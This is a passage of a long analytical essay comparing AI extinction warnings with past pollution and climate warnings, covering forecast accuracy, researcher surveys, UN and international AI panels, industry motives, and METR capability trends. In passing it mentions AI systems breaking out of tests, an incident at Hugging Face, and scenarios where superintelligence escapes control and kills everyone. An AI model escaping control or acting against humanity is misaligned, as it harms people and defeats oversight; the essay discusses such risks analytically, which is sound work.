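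Todd included his own forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people guessed. AI had reached 94% by September.

The largest error was about mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

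Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored a different set of forecasts, which covered only 2025, and its assessment was more favorable. The forecasters' median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were fairly close on most other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on one that measures hacking skill. So they predicted about a year ahead quite well, and their errors were mostly in the same direction. By contrast, the old climate forecasts that missed were split fairly evenly between too warm and too cool.

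This record gives mixed support to the argument that earlier warnings proved right. Some of the people who worry most about AI have forecast its speed best. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone. According to Todd, events have since moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described, so its forecasts of how fast AI will improve deserve attention. But the typical AI researcher has forecast even AI research poorly, and experts' warnings don't become more reliable because they underestimated their own field.

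Accurate forecasts of AI capability also don't confirm forecasts of extinction. In their hindcast tests of climate forecasts, Hausfather and colleagues separated how much greenhouse gas people would emit from how strongly the planet would respond. A forecast of AI capability is like a forecast of emissions. A forecast that capability will lead to catastrophe is like a forecast of the planet's response, and nobody has been able to check one against outcomes.

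A little arithmetic shows the difference. The chance of extinction from superintelligence is:

chance that somebody builds it × chance that it kills everyone if they do

Suppose someone put the first number at 20% and the second at 10%, which gives a 2% chance of extinction. Then AI improves much faster than expected, and the first number rises to 80%. The chance of extinction is now 8%. That is four times as high, so fast progress does matter. But the second number is still 10%, and the progress has done nothing to show whether it should have been 0.1% or 90%. (Fast progress could raise it too, by leaving less time to prepare.)

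Todd found that AI had become far more capable than most forecasters expected, but most were right that it would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### Do AI researchers agree?

Surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other, mainly because they ask different questions.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey that invited 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI to take part in June and July 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. In a separate question, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

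Critics of the AI warnings can fairly use this to show that extinction does not dominate most researchers' thinking, but not that researchers consider it very unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

The best-known survey to ask for probabilities, run by AI Impacts in 2023, reached 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI Impacts as focused on existential risk, and object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a broader complaint that attention to speculative futures distracts people from harms AI already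 causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

Each side also criticises the other's sample. AI Impacts' *FAQ* claims a response rate of 15% for its own survey and 4% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who report 7.6%. Both figures for the second survey are correct, because 7.6% of the people invited started it and 4.3% gave responses that were analysed. In each survey, at least 85% of those invited did not take part, and nobody knows whether worried researchers are more likely to answer than calm ones.

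In a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. With practical safety measures, the number fell to five. But "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, a global collapse of democracy or $100 billion in financial losses, and the world has survived many losses of that size.

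In May and June 2026, a panel of experts gave the odds of something closer to what Coxon fears. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of all people die within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
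|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the highest figure, 10% by 2100, is for a disaster that most people could survive. Hubinger gives a higher chance of everyone dying within ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

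The two newest polls are small. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether an AI that improves itself could become a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not plausible at all, but nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The next month the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts to estimate the chance that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60% to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number.

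Hinton seems to belong partly to that third group. In an interview quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and also called 10% a reasonable estimate.

Few AI researchers treat the danger as absurd, but they disagree about its size. The top of the Charney group's range was three times the bottom, while estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Climate scientists also reached agreement by testing the mechanism, taking measurements and checking forecasts. AI researchers who answer surveys are giving opinions on a question that nobody has been able to test in those ways, so even a unanimous answer would be weaker evidence than the agreement among climate scientists.

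### Climate science in 1979, or German forests in 1980

Comparing AI warnings with today's climate science is unfair to AI researchers, because climate scientists have had decades to check their forecasts. A better comparison is with climate science in 1979, when the Charney group met to estimate how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Keeling had been recording carbon dioxide for 21 years, but nobody had clearly detected any resulting warming, and only a few years earlier scientists had thought the world was cooling. Politicians would still have been right to take the group's estimate seriously.

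AI risk in 2026 resembles climate change in 1979 in an important way, because the supposed cause is growing quickly and its full effect has not appeared. AI researchers can even point to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, whereas the Charney group had no comparable event. But the group used well-tested physics to calculate a range for warming that has held up for more than forty years, and nobody can yet make a similar calculation for superintelligence.

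A campaigner who cites the 1979 climate warning already knows that it proved right. A fair test needs a warning that had similar support but a different outcome, and Ulrich's 1980 warning about German forests is a good candidate. He had long-running experiments and a real mechanism, but the prediction that Europe's forests would die was an extrapolation from soil damage, and it was wrong.

The argument that AI could cause extinction has a similar gap between what researchers have observed and what they fear. The argument could still be right, and AI capability is still growing, whereas West Germany soon began cutting its emissions. But the strength of the evidence alone doesn't show whether the AI warning will turn out like Charney's or like Ulrich's. The history of pollution is therefore a good reason to investigate the AI warnings and take precautions, but not a reason to think they are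 "probably right".

### Acting without a reliable number

*Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* helps explain why the numbers vary so much. Katzenstein distinguishes calculable risk from uncertainty. In what he calls a "small" world, people know the possible outcomes and can work out the odds, as an insurer does for house fires. In a "large" world, they cannot give reliable odds and may not even have thought of the outcome that matters. He argues that climate change and AI both mix the two, and that more research never removes all the uncertainty. New technology is especially hard to predict, because anyone who knew exactly what a future invention would be could probably start building it now.

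This is a useful warning against treating Hubinger's 10% like an insurer's figure. But grouping climate and AI together hides how much more uncertain the AI risk is. Scientists can give a fairly narrow range for how much the planet will warm when carbon dioxide doubles, even if they can't predict how people will respond. With superintelligence, even the central question of whether it would kill us is uncertain.

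Katzenstein cites the political scientist Bentley Allan, who thinks a warning doesn't need a reliable number before governments will listen. Allan argues that climate scientists gained influence without removing large uncertainties about how much warming would occur, when, and with what results. They succeeded by presenting climate change as a security problem with "uncertain, potentially catastrophic consequences".

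AI researchers could do the same, and some already have. But Allan's claim is about influence, and a warning can be influential and still be wrong, as Ulrich's was.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* gives a different reason for acting early. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but AI changes so fast that clear evidence may come too late to act on. The panel calls this an "evidence dilemma". Suomi made nearly the same point about carbon dioxide in 1979. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who co-chairs the panel, has said that climate change left decades to respond and that AI may not.

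If clear evidence would arrive too late, a government can't reasonably demand it before acting. But this argument applies to any warning of sudden disaster, however weak, so it can't show which warnings deserve action. Governments still have to judge the evidence they have and the harm that acting would do if the warning is wrong. West Germany was wrong about its forests, but the pollutant it cut turned out to be killing people. Restricting AI because of a false warning may not bring a similar unexpected benefit.

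### An IPCC for AI

Bengio leads two attempts to give governments a shared account of the evidence, and both borrow from the IPCC. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC inspired the project. Like the IPCC, it reviews existing research, and its expert panel has members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. According to the UK government, an interim report on general-purpose AI came first, and a full report followed in January 2025.

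The UN panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025, is newer and more formal. Its 40 members come from 37 countries but do not represent their governments. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Like the IPCC, it must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot tell governments which law to pass.

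Ressa told The National that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. The resulting report is more cautious than Coxon's post. Its executive summary says that AI capabilities are advancing faster than methods of managing the risks, and that this gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes, but it gives no odds of extinction. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is a much weaker claim than that such harm is likely. Nobody can guarantee that a new drug is safe before testing it either, though that is why governments require the tests.

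Critics doubt that the IPCC can be copied easily. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sets out several problems in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each round of assessments, which leaves time for extensive review. The UN's AI panel must report every year, and its short briefs between reports get even less scrutiny. The resolution that set it up was vague about its procedures because governments could not agree on them. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, though almost every government wanted the panel to be independent of the industry.

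The panel's distance from governments may also be a weakness. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries, so they find it harder to disown the results later. Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in the AI panel, but richer countries refused. Oweke warns that policymakers may ignore the findings of a panel too far removed from governments. But fully copying the IPCC would also bring its problems, since disputes between governments have made its approval process increasingly difficult.

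O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers and researchers to work on harms that already concern the public and to spend less time speculating about future ones. The UN panel covers many of the public's present concerns, including deepfake pornography and chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, so the two kinds of work are compatible, though they compete for time and money.

A deeper problem is that the IPCC summarised a science that already had tested physics and long public records, which a panel can't supply by reviewing papers. The UN panel recognises part of this problem and calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It describes several ways to get better evidence, including harder tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and reports of incidents after release. Most depend on AI companies giving outsiders more access than they do now.

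## Who gains from warning and who gains from doubt

Outsiders get much of their evidence about AI from the companies that build it, so it matters what those companies gain by raising alarm or easing it. The incentives were fairly simple with pollution, because companies that sold or burned fossil fuels gained from doubt, and some of them paid people to spread it.

Politicised sceptics spread doubt about a risk in order to prevent regulation, not to find the truth. Honest scepticism is part of science. Many Swedes doubted Odén's claims about acid rain until his colleagues analysed the data further, as should happen in a scientific dispute. The two kinds of scepticism can sound alike, and one person can have both motives. The best sign of the political kind is that a sceptic keeps repeating an argument after others have refuted it.

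### From tobacco to climate

*Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) traces one set of tactics from cigarettes to global warming. In the 1950s, tobacco companies faced growing evidence that smoking causes cancer. They could delay regulation without proving that cigarettes were safe, by persuading people that scientists were still arguing, because governments are slow to regulate while experts seem to disagree. Other industries later copied these tactics.

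Several of these campaigns involved some of the same people, mostly retired physicists who had become prominent through Cold War weapons and defence work. According to Eliason's notes on *Merchants of Doubt*, Frederick Seitz ran a programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds that distributed $45 million from 1979 to 1985. The money paid for medical research that could supply evidence and expert witnesses for court cases.

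In 1996 Seitz and another physicist, Fred Singer, led an attack on the climate scientist Ben Santer, who had edited a chapter of an IPCC report. Critics accused Santer of changing the text to deceive the public. An industry lobby group sent reporters a nine-page paper that called the changes "scientific cleansing". Truthout's extract from *Merchants of Doubt* explains that Santer made the changes because other scientists had asked for them in review. His accusers also pressed contacts at the Energy Department to fire him.

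The dispute over the ozone layer shows how a refuted argument can survive. In 1990 Dixy Lee Ray, a former head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in a popular book that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the stratosphere than CFCs did. She took the claim from an article by Singer. The chemist Sherwood Rowland replied in 1993 that the figure for one eruption came from chlorine in fallen ash, and that nobody had measured how much had reached the stratosphere. Large eruptions in 1982 and 1991 had each raised hydrogen chloride there by less than 10%, but the level had climbed steadily in the quiet years between them. So volcanoes couldn't be the main source. In 1994 Singer again wrote that most of the chlorine was natural.

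Oreskes and Conway argue that people are entitled to ask about a scientist's motives once the scientist's argument has been refuted, and they follow that order themselves. They think the physicists they write about saw environmental regulation as a threat to free markets and acted mainly from that political conviction.

Historians largely accepted Oreskes and Conway's account but noticed its slant. In the *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* by Hamblin, Weart and colleagues (2011), Spencer Weart called the book mostly "a prosecutor's case, and a convincing one". Mark Carey objected that Oreskes and Conway examined the political pressures on the doubters but hardly mentioned those on other scientists, whose funding also depends on politics. Oreskes and Conway acknowledged that peer review is fallible but replied that the campaigns they described were purely political.

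People who favour regulation can politicise science too. Reason's *Acid Test* (1992) describes the case of Edward Krug, a NAPAP scientist who doubted that acid rain was the main cause of acid lakes. After he said so on the television programme *60 Minutes*, EPA called him a scientist of "limited credibility" and withdrew the accusation only under pressure. Krug was partly right, since lake sediments show that some of the lakes were naturally acid.

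### The Nierenberg panel

The misleading NAPAP summary of 1987 had a precedent in 1982, when President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, commissioned a panel to review the evidence on acid rain. The National Academy of Sciences had reviewed that evidence only a year earlier and called for prompt limits on emissions, but the administration rejected its advice.

The panel's chair, William Nierenberg, was a physicist who ran the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and had never worked on acid rain. LitCharts' study guide to *Merchants of Doubt* says he chose respected experts, including Rowland and Gene Likens, a leading acid rain researcher. The White House chose Singer. The details that follow come from Oreskes and Conway's chapter on the episode, which the blog Sceptic Watch (2012) reproduces at length.

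In June 1983 the panel concluded that the government knew enough to start cutting emissions. Nierenberg himself said that nobody could put 25 million tons of sulphates a year into the Northeast and expect no consequences. The Harvard Crimson's *An Acid Reign* described the panel's report as one of two that changed the whole dispute.

White House staff then edited the panel's draft press release. They cut a paragraph explaining why damage that takes decades to repair can fairly be called irreversible, and a second paragraph warning that harm to soil might spread through the food chain. They also wanted the release to begin with the pollution controls already in place and move directly to the uncertainties. Edits like these can change the impression a text gives without adding anything false.

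That September the panel's vice-chair presented its interim conclusions to a committee of the House of Representatives. Singer wrote to the committee's chairman that the evidence did not support this testimony. Singer did not mention that the panel had split eight to one, with him as the only dissenter.

Singer was also supposed to write a chapter on the economic benefits of controlling acid rain. His colleagues refused to endorse the result, so it became an appendix under his name alone. Keyworth told Nierenberg what to change in the executive summary, and Nierenberg made the changes without asking the panel. When the members found out, one wrote that "tampered with" might not be too strong a description. Likens called the meddling less than honest.

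In May 1984, three months before the full report came out, a House subcommittee rejected a bill to control acid rain by ten votes to nine. Oreskes and Conway blame the doubt-mongering for years of delay. Weart thinks Nierenberg's changes mattered little because "nobody was fooled", and he points out that newspapers had reported the panel's call for action in June 1983. His argument is good when applied to the public, but weaker for a subcommittee that rejected the bill by one vote before it could read the finished report. Still, members from coal states had their own reasons to vote against the bill, and nobody can say that it would have passed if the report had been honest and on time.

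Although Singer was wrong about the evidence of harm, the remedy he proposed in his appendix, letting polluters buy and sell emission rights, was largely right. He gave no analysis or successful example to support it, but Congress adopted the idea in 1990, and it cut sulphur emissions at a much lower cost than critics of the law had feared.

Nierenberg also chaired the committee that wrote *Changing Climate*, the 1983 report that found no case yet for moving away from fossil fuels. Oreskes and Conway believe he softened that report too. His son and two co-authors replied that its conclusions were the consensus of the whole committee and in line with other scientists' views at the time. Weart, in Hamblin and colleagues, concludes that the summary was biased and had real political effects, but that Oreskes and Conway cannot prove Nierenberg distorted it deliberately. The charge about acid rain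 is better supported because documents record who asked for which changes.

### What Exxon's scientists forecast

In 2015 journalists uncovered memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned its managers about global warming, starting in 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature forecasts dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of these with their own models, mostly in collaboration with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

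The researchers used the same two tests as Hausfather and colleagues. Ten of the 16 forecasts matched the observed rise in temperature, and 12 matched the observed warming for a given amount of forcing. (The study's headline figure is that 63% to 83% were accurate. The upper figure comes from counting each graph or table once, since some contained several versions of a forecast. Ten of those 12 passed the temperature test.)

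On average, the forecasts predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as forecasts by universities and governments. The researchers also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's own models averaged 72%. The three forecasts that Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

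Exxon's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would first be detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

The accuracy of the forecasts became clear only with time. In 1982 Exxon knew about as much as academic scientists did, and the Charney group's range was still wide, so a manager could honestly have called the size of the warming uncertain. That defence is much weaker for 2000, after two decades of further research and warming. ExxonMobil denies misleading the public. Supran and colleagues are not neutral, as two of them have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies. But they disclose this, and anyone can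 compare the old graphs with measured temperatures.

### Doubt about superintelligence

In 2018 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, argued that companies could use doubt about superintelligence in the same way. He reasoned that AI might become very profitable, that regulation would threaten those profits, and that companies already had plenty of sceptics to quote or fund.

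Baum expected such a campaign to work even better than the earlier ones, for several reasons. The people who know most about AI often build it, whereas the agronomists who grow tobacco are not the ones who study whether it causes cancer. Many computer scientists were sincerely sceptical because the field had lost funding after its grand early predictions failed, and sceptics with no industry money are more persuasive. No simple experiment can resolve the uncertainty about AI, whereas one can show that carbon dioxide traps heat. Some AI companies also own the search engines and social networks through which people learn about AI.

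*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum's other paper of that year, found "only hints" of this in 2018. The debate was mostly polite, though Etzioni had once quoted a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump and then apologised. Baum also said that the sceptics might be right and that regulation might do more harm than good.

AI companies and their investors have since spent heavily against regulation. In 2025 many of them supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected 99 to 1. That August the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation. But Anthropic opposed the ban. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards, whereas tobacco companies never spent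 on that scale to elect people who would regulate cigarettes.

Baum was therefore right that the industry would fight regulation, but its lobbyists have mostly argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and let China win, rather than disputing the danger. People can accept that argument and still think superintelligence could kill everyone. Some investors do dismiss the danger. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, called fear of it irrational in 2023, but he was openly stating his opinion, and nobody has found private forecasts at his firm that contradict it.

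Baum also foresaw that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for nature. This possibility fits some companies better than his first.

### Companies that warn and keep building

Exxon marked its forecasts as proprietary and told the public that the science was uncertain. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and then kept developing it. This is the main difference between the two industries, and people explain it in at least three ways.

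The most charitable explanation is that the warnings are sincere and the companies keep developing advanced AI because each believes that, if it stopped alone, a less careful rival would develop the technology first. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, so he wasn't advertising its products. Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up unvested shares.

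But "somebody else would do it" is a convenient belief for anyone making money, and an oil company could say the same about its oil. If a company keeps going only because of its rivals, it should welcome a rule that binds all of them. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He may have been worried about Chinese rivals, whom an American law would not bind, but his change of position also suited OpenAI.

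A second explanation is that the warnings are marketing, since saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, says the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks critics should challenge this framing rather than the probabilities. James O'Sullivan argues in the magazine Noema that talk of superintelligence gives authority to the people building it and distracts from harm that AI does now.

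This helps to explain why journalists gave Coxon and Hubinger so much attention. It is less convincing as an account of where the idea came from, because the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines might design ever better machines, and wondered whether people could keep them under control. Frightening people is also a risky way to sell, because it invites lawsuits and regulation. The marketing theory is more convincing if the audience is investors. Even then, it can't replace an estimate of the danger, because whether people could control a superintelligence doesn't depend on who first raised the question.

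The third explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The economics are plausible. If a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million pays half.

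Amodei replied that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer to the charge that the law would crush start-ups, but Anthropic could still have hoped to burden its larger competitors, which had invested less in safety. Sacks's profession also stands to gain from light regulation.

These explanations are compatible. A chief executive can sincerely fear superintelligence, enjoy the publicity and prefer rules that hurt rivals. The mix of motives may also vary between companies, so "the AI industry" is probably too broad a group to accuse or defend as a whole.

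People outside the companies have interests too. *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, a site best known for doubting global warming, blames effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the research on AI risk. The complaint is partly fair, because people who study a danger for a living have some reason to find it serious, but the same was true of the scientists who studied ozone.

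### The word "denialism"

In 2019 Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, attacked Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* in Salon and accused him of "denialism" about AI. Pinker replied in a letter on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True. He said Torres was trying to borrow the force of the phrase "climate denialism". He argued that climate change was real and 97% of climate scientists accepted it, whereas the threat from AI was hypothetical and most AI researchers dismissed it.

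Pinker was right about the word "denier", which implies that the matter is settled and that the person refuses to admit it. The extinction risk from AI was not settled in 2019, and AI researchers still disagree widely about the risk. But his claim that most AI researchers dismiss the threat does not fit the later surveys, in which many took it seriously.

Pinker then made a mistake of his own by questioning Torres's motives. He wrote that Torres was building a career on warnings about AI, and that a book dismissing the danger threatened that career. In a comment below the letter, Torres called the suggestion insulting and pointed to a much longer critique of the book. Torres has since become a fierce critic of the movement that funds much of this research, which is hard to reconcile with Pinker's theory. Even if Pinker had been right about Torres's motives, they would not have been evidence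 about AI.

The word is fairer when someone rejects a fact that anyone can check. In 2018 Pinker wrote, "As far as I know, there are no projects to build an AGI", meaning an AI that can reason across many fields. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* cites a survey that had found 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, where Pinker teaches. His "as far as I know" suggests that he was unaware of them. Someone would deserve the label for repeating the claim today, when several of the world's largest companies openly announce this goal, or for insisting that no AI system has ever broken out of a test.

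Bregman's charge that progressives are retreating like climate deniers is partly right. Some critics of AI have gone from saying that it cannot do something to saying that the thing doesn't matter. But people should drop a claim when the evidence turns against it. These critics resemble climate deniers only if each new position lacks evidence and supports the same conclusion.

### What a motive can show

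A person's motive can affect how far to trust their word, but it cannot make their claim true or false. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, fought limits on them for years, then supported limits in 1986. Critics suspected that it hoped to sell the substitutes, but CFCs destroyed ozone regardless of DuPont's motive.

Motives matter most when outsiders can't check a claim themselves. People then reasonably give more weight to a statement that hurts the speaker. Exxon's memos are persuasive partly for this reason, since an oil company had nothing to gain by inventing global warming in private. A public warning from an AI company is weaker evidence, because it may attract investors or help shape the rules. A warning from someone who gives up money to make it counts for more, but it shows only that the person is sincere, as Ulrich presumably was about Germany's forests, and not that the warning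 is correct.

Private documents would help with AI too. If a company's internal estimates of the danger were much higher or lower than its public ones, that would be good evidence that it was misleading people, though the internal estimates could still be wrong. The public didn't learn of Exxon's memos until journalists found them, 38 years after the first was written.

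## How fast the harm comes and whether it can be undone

Governments had time to correct their mistakes on acid rain, such as relying on tall chimneys and setting too loose a cap on sulphur. The room for error depends on how fast a danger arrives, how large it is and whether people can repair the harm.

### What remains after emissions fall

Rain becomes cleaner almost as soon as sulphur emissions fall, though lakes take decades to recover. But carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, which accumulates, so the harm depends on the total emitted over time. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuel emissions will fall by 0.4% this year, partly because the war with Iran reduced oil use. Carbon dioxide in the air will still reach 427.7 parts per million, 54% above the pre-industrial level, because people are adding far more than land and oceans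 absorb.

If net emissions fell to zero, the planet would roughly stop warming but stay hot for centuries. The oceans would keep warming in response to past emissions, which would warm the surface, but they would also keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which would cool it by nearly the same amount. To bring the temperature down, people would have to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Planting forests helps, but newer methods remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

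Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would cool the planet quickly, but *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) warns that the suppressed warming would return abruptly if the spraying stopped. The paper also cites modelling in which about 2°C of warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would not regrow even if temperatures returned to today's level.

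Some climate damage is permanent on any timescale that matters to people. But the ice would take centuries to melt, and people would still be alive to move away from the coast. Extinction would leave nobody to adapt, and a permanent loss of control over AI is by definition irreversible.

### What one more year adds

Global emissions of carbon dioxide, including those from clearing forests, will be about 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026. The IPCC's best estimate is that each trillion tonnes warms the planet by 0.45°C. One more year at this rate therefore adds:

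0.0433 trillion tonnes × 0.45°C per trillion tonnes ≈ 0.02°C

Observed warming is a little faster. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) puts the human contribution at 0.27°C a decade, or about 0.03°C a year. That figure also includes the effects of methane and other gases, and of a decline in particles that cool the planet. Sulphate particles reflect sunlight, so the clean-up that reduced acid rain has also exposed some warming they had masked.

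For AI, the most widely used measure of progress is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, judged by how long skilled people need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a year, task length therefore grows by a factor of:

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

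The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend holds, they will manage tasks of 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) in a year and 2,700 hours (more than a working year) in two. By comparison, governments took 18 years to get from Odén's newspaper article to the first agreed cuts in sulphur.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because temperature is an effect of emissions, while task length is closer to a cause of the feared harm. A fairer comparison for task length is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which rises by about half a per cent a year.

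### How far to trust the tenfold figure

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of warming. A test score can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better, and a model that completes tasks ten times as long is not ten times as capable in any clear sense. Going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks might change very little about what a model can do in the world, or it might allow the model to run a laboratory.

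METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledged in its original task set: a computer could score every task, no task involved other agents, and few tasks penalized mistakes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a poor guide to reliability.

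The November update added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on some of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, also found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where models can learn from vast numbers of attempts because a computer can grade them.

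The strongest objection comes from records of real work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are more than thirty times as high. He also finds that OpenAI's figure has grown much more slowly than the trend.

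The same company's data look different at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. If success falls with task length in a similar way outside this range, the task length at a given success rate doubled every three to five months, close to METR's estimate. But the agents succeed half the time only on tasks of around two or three hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. If both lengths keep growing at METR's rate, that gap is a delay of about a year. Naam's figures suggest the delay is longer for work that has to be reliable.

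The doubling time seems to describe the past fairly reliably. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put yearly growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons could still be off by a factor of more than two. METR may also have recruited better people for its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

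Nobody knows whether the trend will continue. Earlier in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, which also calculated tenfold yearly growth, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that this share cannot keep growing. The slowdown had not appeared by November.

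Even a small change in pace would matter. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, take three years at a steady 3.6 months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the ten take under two years, and if each takes 10% longer, they take nearly five.

### Whether AI could speed itself up

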